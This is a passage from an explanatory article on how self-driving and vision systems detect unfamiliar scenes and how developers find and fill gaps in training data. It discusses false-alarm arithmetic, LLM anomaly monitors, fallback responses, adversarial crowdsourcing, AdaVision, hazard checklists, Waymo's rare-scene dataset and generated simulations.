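Let $\pi$ be the share of frames that are unfamiliar, $d$ the share of those that a monitor detects and $a$ its false-alarm rate on the rest. The chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)a}$$

Suppose that 1 frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that the monitor detects 95% of unfamiliar frames and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. In a million frames, it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar frames and 49,995 familiar ones, so only about 1 alarm in 527 is real. A car that checks ten frames a second would have a false alarm every two seconds on average.

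Better detection barely helps, because even a perfect $d$ adds only five real alarms. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more, but it would have to fall from 5% to about 1 in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be real. The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that predicts errors, with $\pi$ as the share of frames on which the system makes a harmful error.

A monitor can lower its false-alarm rate by sounding an alarm only after flagging three consecutive frames. If its errors on different frames are independent, the false-alarm rate falls to $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000, while the detection rate falls only to $0.95^3$, or 86%. If 1 group of three frames in 10,000 is unfamiliar, about 41% of alarms are real. At ten frames a second, waiting for the two extra frames delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels 13 feet.

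But the errors are usually not independent, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. If a reflection on a wet road sets off a false alarm in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. If the chance of this is 80%, three flags in a row occur in 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 3.2%, of familiar groups. Even if detection stays at 86%, only about 1 alarm in 370 is real, which is little better than with single frames.

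The OpenVLA results show the same effect. The length and number of the warnings imply that an attempt lasted about 380 steps. If each step had independently had a 5% chance of crossing the threshold, the rule of two consecutive crossings would have produced an average of fewer than one warning per attempt. The actual number was more than three times as high.

Developers calibrate the alarm threshold using scores from normal data. In a method called conformal prediction, they sort $n$ normal scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-a) \rceil$ as the threshold. The false-alarm rate on a new normal frame is then at most $a$. The proof assumes that every order of the new frame and the old ones is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks. To guarantee a rate of 1 in 10,500, developers need at least 10,499 calibration frames,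 and these can't simply be consecutive frames from one drive.

Mahato and Ren caution that the guarantee may not hold when frames depend on one another or conditions change. It is also an average over the mix of conditions in the calibration data. If a tenth of trips are rainy, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate overall could have false alarms on 1% of frames on dry trips and 41% on rainy ones, which would make it useless in a week of rain. Calibration limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect anything.

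### Traffic lights on a truck

Some failures occur even when every object is familiar and correctly labeled. A Tesla driving behind a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights displayed a stream of lights passing through the car. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, point out that the car had detected the lights correctly. Trucks and traffic lights are both common, but the software didn't take into account that lights on a truck don't control traffic.

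One study tested whether a language model, which has learned from large amounts of text which things usually occur together, could notice when something might confuse a self-driving car. Twice a second, an object detector produced a written list of the objects in a simulated car's view and their positions. The language model received this list with instructions to reason step by step about anything that might confuse the car.

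The monitor flagged 92% of the odd scenes, which included stop signs printed on billboards and an elephant in the next lane, and 84% of those with traffic lights on a truck. But it also raised an alarm in 22% of ordinary observations, or about 26 times a minute, and in 46% of observations from drives past ordinary traffic lights.

The detection rates are generous because the researchers counted one alarm at any point while the odd object was in view as a success, but counted false alarms per observation. On the drives with a truck, the false-alarm rate was 20%. If the truck was in view for five observations, a monitor that sounded alarms at random at that rate would have been credited with detecting it 67% of the time. The comparison with Mahalanobis distance is better evidence, because that method had about the same overall false-alarm rate but flagged only 48% of the odd scenes.

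Most of the errors came from the object detector, which, for example, sometimes mistook a real stop sign for a picture of one on a billboard. With perfect descriptions from the simulator, the language model flagged every odd scene and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%. But it caught only 9% of the car's own mistakes in identifying objects. A conventional uncertainty score with a similar false-alarm rate caught 80%, so a car would need both kinds of monitor.

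*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Loukas, Bassir and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar design on twelve real scenes that had confused driverless cars. The researchers supplied the object detector in advance with phrases describing the oddities, such as a maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights, so the test shows little about scenes that nobody has described beforehand.

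Language models can also be too slow. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a fast check that runs 20 times a second on a robot's own computer, 357 times as fast as querying GPT-4 over the internet. That implies GPT-4 took about 18 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels nearly a quarter of a mile. Newer models may well answer faster, but a car may have only a second or two to react.

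The AESOP system works in two stages. The fast stage compares a summary of the current scene with summaries of past normal scenes and raises an alarm if even the closest match is poor. A larger language model runs only after an alarm, and decides whether the oddity is dangerous and which fallback to use. While the model runs, the robot follows only paths from which it can still either continue or carry out any of the fallbacks. This protects the robot only if the model finishes within the longest delay the engineers allowed for and one of the fallbacks they prepared is safe in that situation.

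### Slowing, stopping and asking for help

The comparison of harms for the flooded road also applies to alarms. If 1 alarm in 527 is real, an emergency stop is worthwhile only if ignoring a real hazard is more than 526 times as bad as stopping for nothing. A sudden stop on a freeway may not meet that standard.

Slowing down slightly is much less disruptive. A car that drops from 45 to 35 mph needs about 40% less distance to brake, and its monitor can check more frames before the car reaches the hazard. But slowing isn't enough for every hazard, as the San Antonio flood showed.

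Handing control to a person in the vehicle works only if that person is watching the road or has time to start watching it. At 65 mph, a car covers nearly 480 feet in five seconds. Uber's alert in Tempe came too late for even an attentive driver to act on, and a robotaxi usually has no human driver.

A remote assistant can interpret scenes that the software can't, but the car has to wait somewhere safe for the answer, and the answer can be wrong, as it was beside the school bus in Austin. False alarms also determine how many assistants a company needs. At ten frames a second and a 5% false-alarm rate, one car would send 1,800 queries an hour, enough to keep 15 people busy if each query took 30 seconds to answer. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,500 frames, one person could serve about 35 cars.

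Stopping is safe only in some places, though it is often treated as the safe default. In Elhafsi and colleagues' simulations, the misleading signs and lights made the car stop in the middle of intersections and on the freeway. A monitor that stopped the car for a false alarm could leave it in the same places, or on a railway crossing, in rising water or in the path of a fire engine. A drone can't hover indefinitely because its battery will run out, and Sinha, Sharma and colleagues warn that an emergency landing could put it on a busy road.

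Reaching a safer stopping place usually requires more driving, and so more reliance on software that may be failing. To pull over, a car has to find the edge of the road and check for cyclists. If mud on a camera set off the alarm, the car can't use that camera for either task, so it needs a second sensor or must stop in its lane. Braking in the lane requires the least perception, but it leaves the car where other drivers don't expect it.

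## How people find and fill gaps in the training data

An alarm can limit the harm from a gap in the training data, but developers need new data or a new rule to close the gap. They have to find it first, and they can't rely on the model's confidence to do so.

### Mistakes that confidence hides

Labeling pictures is slow and expensive, so developers often use the model to choose which new pictures people should label. They usually pick the ones it is least confident about, a method called uncertainty sampling. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* gives the example of a photo that may show a cat. A person checks the photo only if the model is unsure.

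Uncertainty sampling would not select the aeroplane that the classifier in the first section confidently labeled as a cat. Suppose a classifier makes 400 mistakes on 100,000 pictures, 300 with confidence below 60% and 100 with confidence above 99%. If its confidence is below 60% on 2,000 pictures in total, and reviewers have time to check 2,000, uncertainty sampling finds all 300 low-confidence mistakes and none of the high-confidence ones. A random sample of 2,000 would find about six low-confidence mistakes and two high-confidence ones.

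Researchers call the confident mistakes unknown unknowns. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, argue that finding them requires input from outside the model. Random checks provide this, but they are slow when the important cases are rare. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, give the example of a filter for hate speech, which appears on fewer than 1 in 1,000 web pages. If the filter is right about 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, about 1 page in 20,000 is a hateful page it missed. A reviewer who reads 20,000 random pages to find it will also see about 1,000 harmless pages that the filter blocked.

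People can search better than this because they know things that aren't in the data. They can imagine what could happen, such as a mattress sliding off a car's roof, even if no camera has recorded it. They can judge which mistakes would do the most harm. They also know the right way to respond to many scenes they have never seen, such as a police traffic break.

### Paying people to beat a classifier

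Attenberg and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk to submit web pages that a filter would get wrong. They tested one filter for hate speech and another for adult content, and trusted reviewers checked the submissions.

The researchers needed several attempts to get the incentives right. At first, workers waited up to a few hours to find out whether they had succeeded. When the researchers began to show the filter's answer immediately, workers looked for the easiest mistakes to find, which were harmless pages that the filter blocked. Some cheated by insisting that the filter's correct answers were wrong. In the final version, workers looked for each kind of mistake separately and earned up to 50 cents for a page, with the largest payments for mistakes the filter had made with high confidence.

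For comparison, reviewers ran a standard test on pages drawn equally from every level of each filter's confidence. They found mistakes on 9% of pages for the hate-speech filter and 16% for the adult-content filter. Among the pages that workers submitted, the rates were 27% and just over 25%, respectively. A quarter of the mistakes the workers found were severe, meaning the filter had classified an offensive page as harmless with 100% confidence.

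Workers could see the filter's answer before they submitted a page, so they may have discarded many failed attempts. The percentages therefore don't show how much effort each mistake took to find. A further test suggests that the workers had found whole areas of failure rather than isolated errors. A new classifier trained on some of their finds did well on the rest but poorly on the mistakes from the standard test, and one trained on the standard test's mistakes did well on others of that kind but poorly on the workers' finds. Fixing the filter's low-confidence mistakes would probably have left its high-confidence ones in place.

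The approach used with these web page filters also works with pictures. Android Police's *Machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet* (2021) describes a public challenge in which Google asked people to find photographs that a model would confidently get wrong, using 24 labels from a large collection. Some candidates showed rare subjects, such as uncommon dog breeds, and others were tricky because of their angle or framing. Workers can also get a hint about where to look. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a method that approximates a model's confident predictions with simple rules, then asks workers to find exceptions. If the rule were "a large animal on grass is a cow", a worker might look for a horse in a meadow.

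### Searching five billion pictures

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, built a tool called AdaVision that helps people search for mistakes among five billion web images. A user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and CLIP finds the pictures that match it best. The model under test labels these pictures, and the user marks a few of its answers as right, wrong or off-topic. AdaVision then searches again with a mixture of the topic and the pictures the model got wrong:

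$$q = \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\alpha)}{\sin\alpha}\,q_{\text{img}} + \frac{\sin(\lambda\alpha)}{\sin\alpha}\,q_{\text{text}}$$

Here $q_{\text{text}}$ is CLIP's feature vector for the topic, $q_{\text{img}}$ is a random blend of up to three marked pictures, and $\alpha$ is the angle between the two vectors. The tool picks $\lambda$ at random between 0 and 1. It searches with only the words when $\lambda$ is 1 and only the pictures when $\lambda$ is 0. If the model gets a snowy stop sign wrong, the next search brings up more snowy stop signs. The language model GPT-3 suggests further topics.

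Forty people with graduate-level training used AdaVision and a plain search tool for 15 to 20 minutes each. They found nearly twice as many mistakes with AdaVision. Twelve people found at least two separate groups of mistakes with AdaVision, but only one did so with the plain tool. In one group, Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs partly covered in snow, and in another, a large ImageNet classifier tended to label kitchen counters as microwaves.

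The researchers also tried Domino, a program that groups a model's mistakes on a test set and writes a caption for each group. The ImageNet classifier misclassified only 7% to 9% of new pictures that matched Domino's captions, compared with 28% for the topics people had found with AdaVision. The researchers left out the many Domino captions that made no sense. Human judgment alone doesn't explain the difference, because Domino had only ImageNet's test pictures to work with, while AdaVision's users could search billions of pictures.

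To test whether the pictures they had found could fix the classifier, Gao and colleagues trained it further on 600 of them, 20 from each of 30 topics. The topics covered six kinds of object, such as bananas and brooms. They trained a second copy on 600 ordinary web pictures of the same objects.

| Accuracy on | Before | After ordinary pictures | After AdaVision pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New web pictures of the 30 topics | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
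| The same topics from Google Images | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Contrasting topics | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| Five shifted test sets, the six objects | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| Five shifted test sets, all objects | 77.7% | 78.0% | 78.2% |

Accuracy on the contrasting topics shows whether the classifier learned new shortcuts. If it had learned to answer "banana" for every kitchen counter, it would have done worse on microwaves in kitchens, but it did not. Adding ordinary web pictures of these objects produced 9.9 of the 18.6 points gained on the 30 topics, or more than half, and the rest came from choosing difficult pictures.

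AdaVision also depends on what its picture collection contains and on what CLIP can distinguish. Gao and colleagues warn that AdaVision may not suit medical or satellite images. Repairing an object detector would take extra work, because someone has to draw a box around each object the detector missed.

### A cardboard box on the seventh day

People can also act out the missing situations. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells a story from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). The US military's research agency, DARPA, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. A group of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day they tried to touch it without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters (300 yards in WashU's *The AI Battlefield*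 (2023)), two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

According to Scharre, the system had learned to recognize people walking and little else. The story comes from a DARPA official, Phil Root, and the published accounts don't describe the model or how often it raised false alarms. Scharre also cautions that the result doesn't indicate what such systems could do by 2023. The test is still a good example of how fast people can find a gap when they have a clear goal and see results immediately. The Marines only had to think of ways to approach that didn't look like walking, which didn't require knowing how the detector worked.

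Training on pictures of moving boxes would help against that trick, but an opponent would then look for another one. The Good-Turing estimate can't predict how often new tricks will appear, because an opponent keeps changing the mix of situations.

### Lists of visual hazards

People who rely on imagination alone to list hazards cover them unevenly, since they tend to think of elephants on the road before a slightly loose lens. Engineers in chemical plants have long used hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) to search for dangers more systematically. *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) describes a version for computer vision called CV-HAZOP.

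The analysts divide the process of taking and interpreting a picture into parts and list each part's parameters. They then combine every parameter with every word from a fixed set, such as "more", "faster" or "before". For example, "more" brightness from a light source might mean glare from a low sun, and "faster" movement of an object might mean a blurred outline. Experts decide what each combination could mean in practice, what harm it could cause and which entries are duplicates. The finished list has 1,470 entries.

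Zendel and his coauthors tested the list on stereo vision, which estimates distances by comparing pictures from two cameras. In three standard datasets, they marked the areas that were difficult according to the list. Several stereo programs made significantly more errors in those areas than in control areas. The team also found that five major stereo datasets contained few of the listed hazards, so a program could score well on all five without being tested on many of the conditions likely to make it fail.

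The team then used the list to collect WildDash, a test set of road scenes from around the world. The pictures are sorted by hazard, so a developer can measure how much each hazard reduces a program's accuracy. WildDash also includes negative tests, which are pictures that the program shouldn't be able to interpret. The program should report a failure on these pictures, whereas most tests reward a guess at least as much as a reported failure.

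CV-HAZOP mostly covers conditions that make the image itself worse. It would lead a developer to collect pictures of flashing lights in glare, but the developer wouldn't learn from it that a car must wait for a school bus. It also lists hazards one at a time rather than in combination, and its 1,470 entries form more than a million possible pairs.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken. It classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them, and calls for developers to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazards. A checklist can reveal a hazard developers didn't know about, but they still have to address it, which Uber didn't do for jaywalkers in Tempe.

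### What development teams do

Few teams seem to search this systematically. For *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, each with at least three years' experience, who worked on systems such as X-ray diagnosis and airport luggage screening. They gave each practitioner a hypothetical vision model and asked them to decide whether to release it or repair it first.

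The practitioners followed very different procedures and judged subjectively when a model was ready. They could find and correct some failures but overlooked others. Most did not know the research on debugging models, even where it could have helped them. Balayn and colleagues conclude that practitioners need more guidance and better tools, including for problems in the content of the training data.

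The researchers found participants partly through their own contacts, and 18 people can't represent a whole industry. Teams that build driverless cars may well be more systematic than teams that build business software. Still, the interviews make it risky to assume that a developer has used a method just because researchers have published it.

### From one failure to many examples

A single failure gives developers too little data to retrain a model. They therefore search their recordings for similar scenes, label them, retrain the model and test it on scenes held back from training. If they have no similar recordings, they can stage the scene, as Waymo did with the buses in Austin. They should repeat the old tests, because fixing one failure can make the model worse at something else. They also need ordinary scenes from the same cameras as the new ones. Otherwise the model can use an image's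 source as a shortcut, as happened when researchers pooled X-rays from two hospitals.

Software can do most of the searching for rare scenes. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team extracted such scenes from Waymo's driving records. Waymo's software had already labeled the objects, their movements and the map in each recording, so the team could write rules to find scenes such as a cyclist losing control or an emergency vehicle blocking the road. They also used Google's Gemini model to search for unusual objects. In one 6,391,012-mile set of recordings, the automatic search selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or 0.03% of the total.

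With the automatic search, reviewers had to look at about three miles of driving for each mile they kept, instead of about 3,000. But nobody reviewed the 99.9% of miles that the search discarded, so these figures don't show how many rare scenes it missed. If it missed half of them, a reviewer would have to watch about 3,000 discarded miles to find one. The misses are also unlikely to be random, because the search rules depend on labels that software produced. An object that the software failed to detect can't trigger a rule about that object, even though developers would most like to find such objects.

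Waymo's published dataset contains 4,021 scenes of 20 seconds each. Its categories include road closures for construction, people in uniform directing traffic, and flooded roads. Within about seven months after its publication, Waymo's cars had driven past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix, into a flood in San Antonio, and away despite an officer's signal to stop. Listing these hazards in advance evidently didn't prevent the failures, though the dataset is for outside researchers and Waymo hasn't disclosed how much similar material it used to train its own cars.

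### Choosing the right response

Rare driving scenes need labels that show how the car should act, not just the names of objects. Copying what the recorded driver did isn't always best, so Xu and colleagues asked trained raters to judge several possible paths.

The raters first mark the moment when the problem becomes visible. A program generates up to 64 paths for the next five seconds and narrows them to about a dozen, and the raters select three. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct two points for a safety or traffic-law violation or a late reaction, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They deduct further points for combined faults. At least one of the three paths must be acceptable.

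A driving model then gets a score according to how close its own planned path comes to a rated one:

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\;0)}, \qquad d = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\; \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the raters' score, $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the distances along the road and to the side between the two paths, and $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$ are the allowed distances. At speeds above about 25 mph, the allowed distance to the side after five seconds is 1.8 meters. If the model's path is 2.2 meters to the side of a path rated 10, $d$ is 1.22 and the score is about 6.0. The model gets the best of its three scores, averaged over the positions after three and five seconds, but never less than 4.

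This measure can give very different results from the usual one, the distance from the recorded car's path. A model called WayNet was among the closest to the recorded paths, but it scored well below most other models on the raters' measure. This is good evidence that human judgment adds information the recordings lack.

The benefit of training on the rare scenes is less clear. On a separate test of such scenes, a model scored 7.14 without the dataset and 7.22 after training on it. Adding views from more cameras raised the score to 7.30, and generating several answers for each scene raised it to 7.39. Training on the rare scenes helped no more than either of the other two changes, and a gain of 0.08 on a scale from 4 to 10 may partly be chance. However, the researchers ran the experiment to check their scoring method, and the dataset has only 2,037 training scenes. The test also compares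 planned paths without letting the model drive, so it doesn't show what would happen after the model's early mistakes changed the scene.

### Scenes that nobody recorded

Some situations are too rare or too dangerous to record. In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which generates artificial ones. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo adapted Genie 3 to produce lidar measurements as well as camera images.

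Many earlier simulators rebuild recorded drives. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), which describes a similar generative model, notes that these simulators struggle with scenes that differ much from the original recording. If a simulated car turns down a street that the real car only drove past, the simulator has no pictures of that street, but a generative model can invent it.

Waymo's engineers can describe a scene in words, arrange the roads, traffic signals and other road users, or send the simulated car along a different path. Their examples include a tornado, an elephant, a car with loose furniture on its roof, and a flooded cul-de-sac. In these examples people choose the subject and the model fills in the details, so the model can't by itself reveal a gap that none of them has thought of. Software could also suggest subjects, as GPT-3 did for AdaVision, or randomly change the weather and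 traffic in thousands of recorded drives. Someone would still have to decide which of the resulting failures were realistic and worth fixing.

Waymo doesn't report any measured effect on real roads. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reported the company's prediction that the technology would help it expand into more markets.

A measurement would be useful for two reasons. A generated flood may look convincing while its lidar reflections are wrong, because Genie 3 learned from ordinary video and Waymo has little flood data to correct it with. The model may therefore be least accurate in the situations where engineers need it most. Training on its scenes could also teach a network a shortcut. If every elephant in the training data is generated, the network can learn to detect traces of the generator instead of the elephant, and then miss a real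 one. Generating ordinary scenes as well would make those traces less useful as a cue.

Waymo published its simulated flood about two months before the car in San Antonio drove into a real one. The company hasn't said whether it had tested its planner on such scenes, so the accident doesn't prove that simulated floods fail to help. But the car had detected the water, so more realistic images of floods would have helped little unless the simulation also penalized driving into the water.

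The most direct test of generated scenes would be to train two copies of the same software, one with the scenes and one without, and compare them on real recordings of the same kinds of event. Waymo's model can convert dashcam videos into simulations, so the recordings needn't come from Waymo's own cars.

Waiting for results from the road would take much longer. Suppose a fleet makes a certain mistake 11 times in six weeks, and new training halves the rate. The fleet should then make the mistake five or six times in the next six weeks. But even if the training had done nothing, there would be an 8% chance of six or fewer mistakes, and a higher chance if the mistakes tend to cluster.

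### Whether people need to choose

Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, tested what happens when researchers don't choose the training pictures. They trained networks on a billion random, unlabeled public Instagram pictures by having them match different crops and altered versions of the same picture. They trained other networks the same way on ImageNet and on ImageNet-22K, a larger curated collection. They then trained every network on ImageNet's labels and tested it on unfamiliar pictures. The table compares networks of the same design and size.

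| First trained on | Pictures | ImageNet | Sketches | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 82.9% | 32.0% | 44.7% |
| ImageNet-22K | 14 million | 83.9% | 37.9% | 50.0% |
| Random Instagram pictures | 1 billion | 84.5% | 40.2% | 54.3% |

The billion random Instagram pictures gave the best results on every test, so careful selection isn't necessary for a robust network. But that collection was also about 70 times as large as ImageNet-22K. On ObjectNet, moving from the small curated collection to the larger one gained 5.3 points, and moving to the Instagram pictures gained another 4.3. A billion curated pictures might have done better still, but the experiment didn't test that.

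Random selection also copies the imbalances of its source, since Instagram's users decide what to photograph and post. Goyal and colleagues tested networks on household objects from 54 countries, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses. The network trained on Instagram images was more accurate than one trained on ImageNet's labels, scoring 59.5% rather than 48.3% in low-income homes and 86.0% rather than 77.9% in high-income ones. The improvement was larger in low-income homes, but a gap of more than 26 points remained between the two groups. A network about 14 times as large was only 0.2 points more accurate in low-income homes.

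Meta, where most of these researchers worked, returned to selecting pictures for its later DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, but used software to do it. For DINOv2, it started from curated collections and retrieved similar pictures from a much larger pool. For DINOv3, it also used clustering, grouping pictures with similar features and then drawing more evenly from the groups.

Suppose a pool of a million road pictures falls into 100 groups, the smallest of which contains 100 pictures of floods. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about one flood picture. Taking 100 pictures from each group also gives 10,000, but it includes all 100 flood pictures without anyone having to think of floods in advance.

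Clustering works only if the network's features separate floods from other wet streets. If they don't, the floods end up in a large group of rainy scenes and stay rare. Clustering also gives no extra weight to dangerous situations, so 100 pictures spoiled by a dirty lens count as much as the 100 pictures of floods. And it can't add a situation missing from the pool, such as a patrol car's traffic break if no camera has recorded one.

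Broad coverage therefore doesn't require people to choose the pictures, and having them do so would be slow. Their choices help most with situations that somebody has already recognized as important. In the AdaVision experiment, choosing difficult pictures instead of ordinary ones added 8.7 points on the chosen topics, 1.9 points on the same objects in other test sets, and 0.2 points on all objects in those sets. Repairing one failure this way probably won't protect against others.

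People are harder to replace in finding and filling gaps in the training data when the common response to a situation is wrong. Many human drivers in Austin also pass stopped school buses illegally, so software trained only to imitate the city's drivers could learn to do the same.
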